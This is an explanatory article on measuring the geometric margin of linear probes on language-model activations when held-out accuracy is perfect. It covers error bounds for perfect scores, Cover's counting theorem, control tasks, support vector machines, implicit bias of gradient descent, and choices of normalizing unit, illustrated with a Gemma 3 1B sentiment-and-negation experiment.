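# Measuring the margin of a linear probe when its accuracy is perfect

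## What a linear probe measures, and two probes that both scored 1.000

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a given concept in an easily usable form. For example, a probe on a language model might distinguish positive from negative sentiment or identify the tense of a verb. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, the fraction of test examples it labels correctly. Probes on trained language models often reach or come close to the maximum of 1.000. A score of 1.000 means that the probe told the two classes apart on every test example, but it doesn't show how far apart the classes lie, and therefore how small a disturbance would mix them up.

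### Activations, layers and probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward module transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the list already at each position. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Its numbers at one layer and one position are an activation, usually written h.

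Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers each, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). An activation h can be treated as a point in a space of 1,152 dimensions. A prompt of ten tokens yields ten such points at every layer. To get one point per prompt at a given layer, a researcher either picks the point for a single token, often the last, or averages the points for all the tokens ("mean pooling").

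A probe for a two-way concept has one weight for each number in h, plus a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b to get the raw score, w·h + b. If the raw score is positive, the probe predicts one class (say, positive sentiment), and if it is negative, the probe predicts the other. The points with a raw score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space in two. Training the probe, for example with logistic regression, means searching for weights that put the two classes on opposite sides. The language model's own parameters stay fixed, so the probe can only use structure already in h.

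Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes of this kind for image networks and trained a separate one at each layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on the ImageNet photographs fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no reversals. A layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked, so Alain and Bengio attribute the drop to later layers arranging the same information in a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe measures this arrangement, so it can fail to find a concept that is fully present in a layer. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score also depends on the probe and the examples, not just the model.

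A probe may memorise its training examples, so researchers train it on one part of their data and compute its accuracy on the held-out part. They repeat this at every layer and usually take the concept to be most accessible where accuracy peaks. Much of the field still works this way. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) ranked layers, and the modules inside each layer, by test accuracy, using more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models. It found that the final layer, a common default, is often a poor choice.

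A ranking like that only works if the accuracies differ. On Flowers102, an easy set of flower photographs, three of the four mid-sized vision models that Odonnat and colleagues compare already scored 99.6% or 99.7% at the final layer. An exhaustive search over layers and modules improved those scores by at most 0.1 percentage points. On Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches, the same three models scored around 60%, and the search added between 6.9 and 8.4 points. They link the larger gains to the greater distance between the sketches and the models' training data. That may well be right, but the gains on Flowers102 were also limited because a score of 99.6% leaves only 0.4 points to gain.

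### Accuracy and distance

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) writes accuracy as (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ), the average over N held-out examples of a term that is 1 when the predicted label ŷᵢ equals the true label yᵢ and 0 otherwise. For a two-way probe, the predicted label is the sign of the raw score, so accuracy doesn't depend on the score's size.

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on four prompts at each of two layers. At the first layer, the four points lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 units from the boundary. At the second, they lie 9, 12, 8 and 11 units away. Every point is on the correct side, so accuracy is 1.000 at both layers. If every point moves 0.15 units toward the boundary, accuracy drops to 0.5 at the first layer and stays at 1.000 at the second.

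These layers differ in their geometric margin, which is the straight-line distance from a point to the probe's boundary, positive if the point lies on the correct side and negative if it does not. Accuracy is only the share of points on the correct side. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers, using probe accuracy to track whether the classes are linearly separable and the margin to measure by how much.

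In real models, probes with similar accuracy can differ in their average distance to the boundary. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents along with a question. The paper uses probes to distinguish a model's activations under different kinds of retrieved document, and reports both accuracy and average distance to the boundary over ten training runs. One probe separated activations without documents from activations with random documents, with high accuracy and a large average distance. A probe for another comparison also had high accuracy, but its average distance was substantially smaller.

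Once accuracy stops rising across layers, it can no longer be used to rank them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) includes a probe that tells animals from objects in ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The probe's accuracy levels off around layer 124 and doesn't distinguish the layers from there to the output. The most extensive case among language models is *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which covers 164 concepts at successive checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. Before training, the median probe accuracy was 0.653 and no concept reached 0.99. At every trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the concepts scored 0.99 or more, which makes accuracy useless for ordering concepts, layers or checkpoints. The probes' median margin still changed during training, from 13.8 at an early checkpoint to 16.5 later and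 14.8 at the end.

### Two probes on Gemma 3 1B

A small experiment from June 2026 shows what can and cannot be learned from an accuracy curve that reaches 100%. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Michael Leung (2026) trained probes for two versions of sentiment on Gemma 3 1B, a text-only model and the smallest in a family that runs up to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Leung fitted a logistic-regression probe at 27 points: the input embedding (layer 0) and the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. Each prompt contributed one mean-pooled activation per layer.

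In the plain version, the probe classified the sentiment of adjectives in fixed sentence templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 held out. No sentiment word appeared in both sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. It still scored 1.000 at layer 0, before any attention or feedforward module had run. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in almost every layer and fell to about 0.96–0.98 in the deepest ones, a difference of one or two mistakes on the 48 held-out prompts.

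Leung's explanation is that the embedding table already places words of similar meaning near one another. "Glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens with neighbouring vectors, so the same boundary works for both. The perfect score was real in the sense that the probe did much better than a control probe with randomly permuted labels. (The largest gap was 0.73, at layer 3, which puts the control's accuracy at about 0.27. That is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the control was rather erratic on 48 prompts.) But the score could not show where the model works out sentiment, because these prompts don't require it to. The flat accuracy curve from layer 0 reflects Leung's templates as much as Gemma, and other text gives different curves. For example, *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, a probing study of Meta's LLaMA models, finds that the middle layers are best for binary sentiment.

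For the other version, Leung chose a label that no single word predicts. Each prompt contained a positive or negative adjective, with or without a negation. The label was the exclusive-or (XOR) of "the adjective is positive" and "the prompt contains a negation", so it was positive when exactly one of these was true. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, while "not wonderful" (both true) and "terrible" (neither true) count as negative. Half of the positive class therefore has a negative adjective, and the presence of "not" is equally uninformative. A linear classifier whose only input is which tokens occur in the prompt cannot represent this label, and Leung's baseline of this type scored at chance.

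There were 192 training prompts and 64 held-out ones. The accuracies in the table are Leung's, and the counts follow from them.

| Layer | Held-out accuracy | Correct out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.500 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 56 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 62 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 63 |
| 8 to 26 | 1.000 | 64 |

The control with permuted labels stayed near chance throughout. The changes in the probe's accuracy over layers 1 to 3 probably mean little, since random guessing on 64 prompts would get 32 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Accuracy clearly rises from layer 4.

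Both curves reach 1.000, but their shapes lead to opposite conclusions. Plain sentiment was already linearly separable in the input, whereas negated sentiment became separable over roughly the first eight layers of the model. Leung calls these layers the concept's allocation zone, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) defines as a region of depth in which a concept becomes separable. Leung had access only to the first version of that paper in June. Henry issued a second version in August 2026 that corrects and retracts some of the first version's claims, but Leung's argument depends only on the definition.

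Leung cautions that a probe on averaged activations shows the layer at which a linear rule can first read the negated sentiment, but does not identify the attention heads or feedforward modules that combine the adjective with the negation. This probe first makes no mistakes at layer 8, which doesn't show that the computation happens there. The experiment also comes from one researcher's blog post and covers one small model and a few hundred template prompts. Leung has published companion code, so others can check the curves, but on its own the post is better evidence about how probes behave than about how language models in general process negation.

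Leung acknowledges the limitation that matters most for the margin. The post says that the concept is "still comfortably separable" from layer 8 on, so the design cannot measure a margin, whereas a harder or noisier composed concept would. This conclusion about the design is correct as far as accuracy goes, but "comfortably" goes beyond the evidence, because 64 correct answers out of 64 are compatible both with points far from the boundary and with points that only just clear it. There is also little reason to assume that the layers on the plateau are alike. Henry tracked the separation between classes in 35 models, for seven concepts including sentiment and negation, and found that it often rises and falls several times across a model's layers. An accuracy of 1.000 at every layer could hide such changes. The one or two mistakes on plain sentiment in Gemma's deepest layers might be due to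 a decline in separation or to chance.

The probe for negated sentiment thus makes no mistakes at nineteen consecutive layers of Gemma 3 1B. We can't tell from its accuracy which of these layers separate the concept by a wide margin and which barely separate it.

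## Checking that a perfect score is not due to chance, dimension or leakage

A margin is worth computing only if the perfect score is genuine. A probe can score 1.000 because the test set was too small to reveal its mistakes, or because the test prompts were close copies of the training prompts. It can also score 1.000 on the training set because, with enough dimensions, a linear boundary can separate the examples however they are labeled.

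### How many errors a perfect test can miss

A probe that labels 64 balanced prompts at random has a 1 in 2^64 chance of getting them all right, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. The realistic worry is that a good probe makes occasional errors that didn't show up in the test. A probe that mislabels 2% of all prompts of a given kind will still get 64 out of 64 in about 27% of tests, since 0.98^64 ≈ 0.27.

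The usual error bar does not show the uncertainty in a perfect score. The standard error for an accuracy a on n prompts is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is zero when a = 1. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), which argues against this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples, points out that the interval then has zero width, as if the result were certain. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, has the same problem because every resample of 64 correct answers contains only correct answers.

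An exact bound takes two lines. Suppose the probe's true error rate is e and the prompts are independent. The probability of no errors in n prompts is (1 − e)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the error rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the error rate is 6.1% for 48 prompts and 4.6% for 64. (The shortcut 3/n gives 6.3% and 4.7%.) The perfect scores on Gemma 3 1B are therefore compatible with true accuracies as low as about 94% for plain sentiment and 95.4% for negated sentiment. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 prompts without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995.

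Other conventions change these figures only slightly. The two-sided version of the exact bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows error rates up to 7.4% and 5.6%. Bowyer and colleagues consider that interval wider than necessary and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over accuracies. The Bayesian one-sided bounds are 5.9% and 4.5%. Avoiding the standard formula matters much more than choosing among these methods. In simulations with 100 questions, that formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

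The weakest assumption is that the prompts are independent. Researchers often build probing datasets by inserting words into a few sentence templates, so a probe that handles one prompt correctly will probably also handle others that share its template or inserted word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which results within a group are perfectly correlated and the whole group counts as one observation. Suppose 48 held-out prompts combine twelve adjectives with four templates. If the probe gets each adjective right in all four templates or in none, there are only twelve observations, and the bound rises from 6.1% to 22%. If its success depends on the template instead, there are four observations and the bound is 53%.

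A researcher with a perfect score can't tell from the results how strongly those within the same group are correlated. The standard correction, the clustered standard error, is calculated from each result's deviation from the mean. With a perfect score, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had correct coverage at every sample size. That model needs assumptions about how much groups differ. Collecting more groups is simpler, but it requires new templates, since a hundred new prompts in the old ones may add very little.

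The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the layer in advance. At an error rate of 4.6%, a probe has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 64 prompts. With 27 independent probes at that error rate, the chance that at least one is perfect would be 75%. Probes at neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure is lower, but reporting only the best layer still tends to overstate accuracy. Leung's negated-sentiment probe made no mistakes at nineteen consecutive layers, which makes a lucky pick unlikely. However, this isn't nineteen times as much evidence, because all the layers used the same 64 prompts.

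### Separating any labels in a thousand dimensions

Held-out prompts are necessary because a linear probe can fit its training set too easily. Thomas Cover's function counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact extent of this. There are 2^p ways to divide p points into two classes, and the theorem counts how many of these labelings a hyperplane can separate. For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, the number is

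C(p, d) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d−1)]

where (p−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i items from p−1, and is zero if i is larger than p−1. The points must be in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labeling of the first p points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, d−1) labelings extend in both ways. Hence C(p+1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d−1), and repeated substitution gives the sum above. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving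 the result in two and three dimensions in 1826 and Schläfli with proving the general case.

Most probes include a constant b, so their boundaries need not pass through the origin. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 turns b into an ordinary weight, and the count becomes C(p, d+1). For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings are separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labelings that put one diagonal pair in one class and the other pair in the other class. If the horizontal axis represents whether the adjective is positive and the vertical axis represents whether the prompt contains a negation, these exceptions are XOR, which gives the sentiment after negation, and its complement.

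In two dimensions, a hyperplane can thus fail to separate as few as four points. A probe on Gemma 3 1B's 1,152-number activations has 1,153 adjustable parameters, including b. For the 192 training prompts of the negated-sentiment experiment, the sum in the formula includes every nonzero term and comes to 2^192, the number of possible labelings. This would be true in any space of at least 191 dimensions. If the activations are in general position, some probe will fit the 192 prompts perfectly whether their labels record sentiment or coin flips, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence for the concept.

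The table applies the formula to larger training sets at the same width. The entries for 2,200, 2,400 and 2,500 prompts use the normal approximation to the binomial sum.

| Training prompts | Share of all labelings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 192 | 100% |
| 1,153 | 100% |
| 2,200 | 98.8% |
| 2,306 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 2.7% |
| 2,500 | 0.005% |

The share falls to one half at two prompts per parameter. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) proposed this ratio as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. Few probing datasets for a single concept are large enough to exceed it, and wider models require even more prompts.

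Cover also called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set assign it to different classes. With the Gemma experiment's 192 prompts in 1,152 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine the label of any held-out prompt. Even with ten times as many training points as dimensions, about one new point in nine is ambiguous for a randomly chosen separable labeling.

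Probes nevertheless succeed on held-out prompts, for two reasons that Cover explicitly set aside. Points of the same category may bunch together, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the categories. A probe labels new prompts correctly because the activations have some such grouping. Held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of such grouping, although it doesn't identify what the points in each group have in common.

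Prompts built from templates can violate general position, and then extra dimensions don't help. The layer-0 probe for negated sentiment is an example. Its input is the average of a prompt's token embeddings. Multiplying the raw score by the number of tokens leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a sum with one fixed contribution per token. The contributions are T for the template, P for a positive adjective, Q for a negative adjective and N for the negation. The labels require T + P and T + Q + N to be positive, and T + Q and T + P + N to be negative. But each pair adds up to 2T + P + Q + N, which can't be both positive and negative, so no weights work in 1,152 dimensions or any larger number. A probe can succeed on such prompts only after the model's layers have made the activation something other than a sum of separate words.

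### Shuffled labels, control tasks and selectivity

The simplest control is to repeat the whole procedure with randomly permuted labels. Cover's theorem implies that the probe may well fit these labels perfectly in training. It should score about 50% on held-out prompts if the classes are balanced. A clearly higher score suggests unequal class sizes or a bug that lets the test labels reach the probe.

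One permutation isn't enough. Leung's control for plain sentiment fell well below chance at one layer. A possible reason is that a random permutation of 144 labels will often match the true labels slightly more or less than half the time. If sentiment is a prominent direction in the activations, a probe trained on labels that match less than half the time may learn a reversed sentiment rule and so score well below chance against the true labels. Repeating the permutation, say, 100 times shows how widely the control varies and whether the real score lies outside that range.

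A probe can pass this control even if it has only memorised which words go with which class, such as "wonderful" with the positive class. Permuting the labels prompt by prompt breaks their link to individual words as well as to the concept, so accuracy on the control falls to chance whether the probe learned the words or the concept. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address this problem. A control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, in training and in testing, so a probe that can memorise words does well on it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and it is low if memorisation could account for the result.

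Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied this method to 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict a word's lexeme, which is its base word (*walk* for *walked*), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For the control, they assigned a random class to each word form. On English text, the lexeme probes scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in early layers, yet their selectivity was close to zero. The inflection probes scored about 0.9 to 1.0 across the layers, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. In early layers, accuracy alone would barely have distinguished the two properties.

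Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations mostly drive the high lexeme accuracy. Early layers may still encode the lexeme, because a probe that can identify the word form can work out the lexeme and can equally well look up a random label, which makes the control about as easy as the real task. They also caution that the lexeme task has far more classes than the inflection task and that rare words account for most of the errors, so part of the contrast between the tasks may come from difficulty. The finding about probe type is easier to interpret. Small neural network probes reached higher lexeme accuracy than linear probes but had lower selectivity. This suggests that some of the extra accuracy came from memorisation, which is a reason to stay with a linear probe.

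A control task is only useful if the same words appear in training and testing. If the researcher has used different words in each set, as in the Gemma experiment, learning random labels for the training words doesn't help the probe predict those of the test words, so it scores at chance on the control by design. For two balanced classes, selectivity is then accuracy minus 0.5, so it adds no information and reaches its maximum when accuracy does.

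### Splits and the input embedding

If a researcher splits templated prompts at random, near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. Assigning whole groups of related prompts to one set prevents this. Giving each set different filler words rules out a memorised vocabulary. Separating the templates as well rules out a boundary that fits only certain sentence frames, which can happen because the frame affects every activation in the prompt. Prompts that differ by a single word or paraphrase each other also belong in the same set, because otherwise the probe can label a test prompt correctly after training on a near-copy.

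Stricter splits leave less independent evidence. A researcher who holds out one of five templates learns only whether the probe transfers to that template, however many prompts the template generates. Holding out each template in turn uses the data better, but there are still only five groups. None of these splits removes a cue that appears in every prompt of one class, such as its formatting.

Even when the training and test sets share no words, a probe can succeed because the words have similar embeddings. A probe on the input embedding can expose this. The plain-sentiment probe scored 1.000 at layer 0 on unseen words because their embeddings were close to those of the training words. Leung, who used to decode brain states from EEG recordings, compares this to a decoder that works perfectly by picking up eye movements. The remedy in both fields is to choose a contrast in which the shortcut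 cancels out, as it does for negated sentiment. A chance-level score on the input embedding then rules out the meanings of individual words as the source of the probe's success at later layers.

### A genuine separation can still be thin

Suppose a probe makes no errors on several hundred prompts from many independent groups, its controls stay at chance, the splits keep words and templates apart, and the input embedding doesn't contain the concept. Each of these checks compares predicted labels with true ones, so it depends only on the sign of the raw score. Cover's theorem doesn't depend on distance either, since it counts a labeling as separable however narrow the gap. Even a probe that fits shuffled training labels has a positive margin on them.

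In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure separability by finding, among all half-spaces that contain every point of class A, the one that contains the fewest points of class B. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of that number of B points to the size of A, so it equals 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. They prove that the measure stays the same under any map x → Mx + c that sends different points to different points. These maps include rotations but also severe stretching and squashing, so the measure can stay the same while the distance between the classes changes.

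For example, if two classes lie 10 units from the boundary on either side, shrinking the axis that crosses the boundary by a factor of 1,000 leaves them 0.01 units from it. Every point is still on its own side, and a probe whose weights compensate for the change makes the same predictions as before, so its held-out accuracy is still 1.000 and its score on any control is unchanged. (A newly trained probe might not find those weights, because common training methods penalise large ones.) But if the noise in the activations stays the same size, a disturbance of 0.02 units toward the boundary is now enough to turn every correct answer into an error.

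## Computing the margin

A probe's raw scores contain the distance information that accuracy discards. To recover it, a researcher keeps the score of every held-out prompt, converts it to a distance and states that distance in a unit that suits the comparison. This takes a few lines of code, but the result also depends on how long the researcher trained the probe, which unit they chose and which prompts they included.

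### From raw score to normalized margin

Let y be +1 for a prompt in the positive class and −1 for a prompt in the negative class. For each held-out prompt with activation h:

1. Compute the raw score, w·h + b.
2. Multiply it by y and divide by the length of w, written ‖w‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The result, γ = y(w·h + b)/‖w‖, is the geometric margin.
3. Divide γ by a measure u of the activations' scale or spread at that layer. The result, γ/u, is the normalized margin.

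A probe in two dimensions has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so ‖w‖ = 5. A positive prompt at h = (3, 4) has a raw score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and a geometric margin of 20/5 = 4. A probe with w = (30, 40) and b = −50 has the same boundary and predicts the same labels. Its raw score for this prompt is 200, but its geometric margin is still 4. If all activations were ten times larger and the boundary moved to match, the geometric margin would be 40. The unit u would also be ten times larger, so the normalized margin wouldn't change.

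Preprocessing can change the distance that step 2 gives. Many researchers standardize each number in h before training, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the standardized numbers, so dividing by the length of the weight vector gives a distance between standardized activations. To get a distance between the original activations, the researcher must first divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation and adjust b. Both distances are valid, but a margin measured one way can't be compared with a margin measured the other way.

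Some papers use "margin" for the raw score. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which detects unsafe prompts from a chat model's activations before the model replies, fits a regularized logistic regression to standardized activations at each layer and defines its "linear margin" as the signed score. These scores are reasonable inputs to a further classifier, which can reweight the layers. But a plot of them across layers would depend on both the separation of the classes and the length of w, which also differs between layers.

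### The hard-margin support vector machine

If one hyperplane separates the training points, infinitely many do, and each point's margin depends on which hyperplane is used. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the classifier whose closest training point is as far from the boundary as possible. It maximizes the smallest value of yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)/‖w‖ over the training points.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which the closest points score exactly 1 in absolute value. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

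minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

The points that score exactly 1 are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting any other point would not move it.

Researchers usually run a solver that permits violations with a penalty C, and set C very high. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used C = 10¹⁰ to test whether abstracts from six scientific fields are separable in the activations of 11 language models. They left out fields with fewer abstracts than some models have dimensions, because such sets separate trivially, as Cover's theorem implies. They found that separability becomes more pronounced in deeper layers, but measured it by classification accuracy averaged over 15 pairs of fields. Once a pair is perfectly separated, its accuracy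 can't rise any further, even if the margin widens. The margin can be computed from the same fitted classifiers as 1/‖w‖.

A solver may stop before it reaches the optimum. *RAPTOR* (2026) applied a similar test to six probing datasets at 28 layers each and found separable training sets in 152 of 168 cases, with convergence warnings in a nontrivial fraction of runs. Two quick calculations give bounds on the maximum margin. The distance from any separating boundary to the closest training point is a lower bound, even if the solver stopped early. Half the distance between the two class means is an upper bound, because no hyperplane between the means can be further than that from both, and a class mean can't be closer to the boundary than the closest point of its class.

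### Novikoff's bound

The classical reason to care about the margin is that it bounds the number of mistakes made by the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. The perceptron starts with w = 0 and goes through the training points repeatedly. Whenever it misclassifies a point x with label y (a score of zero counts as a mistake), it adds yx to w. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that if every point has length at most R, and some hyperplane through the origin separates them with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes in total.

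The proof compares how fast v·w and ‖w‖ grow, where v is the unit vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane. Each mistake adds at least γ to v·w, so after k mistakes v·w is at least kγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to ‖w‖², because the perceptron only adds points that w currently gets wrong, so ‖w‖ is at most R√k. Since v·w can't exceed ‖w‖, we have kγ ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ (R/γ)².

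The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If a concept has a margin of 0.3R, the perceptron makes at most 11 mistakes, whether the activations have 10 dimensions or 10,000. If the margin is 0.01R, the limit rises to 10,000 mistakes. Later results extend margin-based bounds to unseen data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses these bounds to explain why a linear classifier that fits its training set perfectly can still generalize.

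The bound can also give an upper limit on the margin. The SVM reached zero training errors in 152 cases, but the perceptron that *RAPTOR* included as a check did so within 2,000 passes in only 144. So in at least eight cases, the points were separable but the perceptron failed to separate them. If it ran for all 2,000 passes, it made at least one mistake in each, so (R/γ)² must be at least 2,000 and the widest possible margin for a boundary of the perceptron's type was at most about 2.2% of R.

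### Why logistic-regression weights keep growing

Most probes are logistic regressions rather than SVMs. For a training point with m = y(w·h + b), the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is positive however large m becomes. If the probe separates the training points, doubling w and b doubles every m and lowers every loss. So no finite weights minimize the total loss, and without a penalty on the weights' length, training keeps making them longer.

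Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. After t steps of gradient descent,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM's weight vector and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of w therefore grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of ŵ. This happens because a well-classified point's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e^(−m). A point with m = 5 pulls on the weights about 148 times as hard as an equally long one with m = 10. As the weights grow, these ratios become more extreme, until only the points closest to the boundary matter.

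If we ignore the remainder, a probe trained for a million steps has raw scores twice as large as one trained for a thousand on the same activations, because log t doubles. Soudry and colleagues saw similar growth in an image classifier. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5, although the training error was zero at both points and the validation error only went from 8.92% to 8.9%.

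The probe's direction converges slowly. The gap between its smallest margin and the SVM's shrinks as 1/log t, whereas the loss shrinks as 1/t. If a researcher stops training because the loss is tiny, the probe's boundary may still be noticeably different from the maximum-margin boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimizer in this late phase as lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them.

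Regularization adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which stops the weight vector w from growing beyond a length that depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the probe approaches the maximum-margin classifier, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) sets out. With a penalty of ordinary size, the probe generally differs from that classifier. The same λ also constrains the probe less at a layer with larger activations, so raw scores there come out larger. If every activation is 8 times larger, weights 1/8 the size give the same scores with 1/64 of the penalty. Dividing the activations by a measure of their scale before training avoids this.

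Two common choices also change the direction that the weights approach. The first is learning b as an ordinary weight. Soudry and colleagues prove their theorem for boundaries through the origin, and a probe that learns b this way minimizes ‖w‖² + b² in the limit instead of ‖w‖², so the result differs slightly from the SVM's. Subtracting the training mean from every activation before training usually makes the difference small. The second choice is the optimizer. In one of Soudry and colleagues' demonstrations, plain gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary, but Adam, which adapts its step size to each weight, did not, even after two million epochs.

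The geometric margin is still valid despite these departures, since the formula gives the correct distance to whatever boundary the probe has. But part of a difference in margin between two layers can come from the training recipe, so a researcher should fix the recipe in advance and use it for every probe. Researchers can't use held-out accuracy to choose between recipes that all score 1.000, and choosing the recipe with the widest margin at each layer would bias the results upward.

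### Two representations with the same score

An example shows what the unit has to do. Suppose representations A and B both hold the same concept. Along the probe direction, the direction of w, the two class means lie 6 units on either side of the boundary in A and 3 units on either side in B. In both representations, each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

B's true accuracy is the probability that a normal variable lies less than 3 standard deviations below its mean, which is 0.99865. A's error rate is about one in a billion. On 64 held-out prompts, A will score 64 practically every time, and B has about a 92% chance (0.99865^64) of doing the same. Finding one of B's errors would take about 740 prompts on average.

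The mean margins of the two representations differ by 3 on the same 64 prompts. This is a clear difference, since the standard error of the mean margin is 1/√64 = 0.125 if the prompts are independent. The bootstrap doesn't help when accuracy is perfect, but it works for an average margin because the distances vary. If the prompts share templates or words, the researcher should resample whole groups.

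Multiplying all of B's activations by 8 puts its class means 24 units from the boundary and raises its standard deviation to 8. B's average geometric margin is now four times A's, but its accuracy is still 0.99865 because every distance grew by the same factor. This problem often affects comparisons across layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) finds that the typical size of activations grows about eightfold from early to late layers. An unnormalized margin can therefore rise steeply with depth even if the concept becomes no easier to separate.

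### Choosing a unit

The simplest unit is the root-mean-square (RMS) value of the activations, which is the square root of the average squared number across all activations at the layer. Computing it requires no labels, and dividing the margin by it cancels the factor of 8. An activation of 1,152 numbers has a typical length of √1152 ≈ 34 times the RMS value, so a margin of 3.4 in RMS units is about a tenth of that length. Dividing by the typical length instead gives the same ranking of layers within a model, but not necessarily the same ranking of models with different widths. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) divides by the mean length to compare distances between prompts across layers.

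Anything that all the activations share affects both units. For example, adding the same large vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it raises the RMS value and so lowers the normalized margin. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the RMS value removes this effect.

Some researchers instead scale each activation separately to length 1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that this barely reduces probe accuracy across the concepts it tests, and that probes given only the length perform near chance. This is good evidence that the activation's direction encodes the concept. But the scaling can still change the margins, because dividing each activation by a different number can change which ones lie closest to the boundary. The risk is greater in Gemma, whose activations vary much more in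 length than those of the Llama and Qwen models in that comparison.

The data radius, R, is the largest distance of a training point from the mean. Dividing the margin γ by R gives the ratio γ/R, whose inverse appears in Novikoff's bound. A single unusual prompt can determine R, and R tends to rise as the researcher adds prompts, so this ratio suits comparisons that use the same prompts throughout.

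Within-class spread is the standard deviation of each class's positions along the probe direction. In this unit, A's average margin is 6 and B's is 3, and multiplying B's activations by 8 doesn't change its margin. Of the simple units, this one is most directly related to the error rate for new prompts of the same kind. But it depends heavily on the prompts. Near-identical templated prompts have little spread, so they can produce a very large normalized margin even if the class means are close together.

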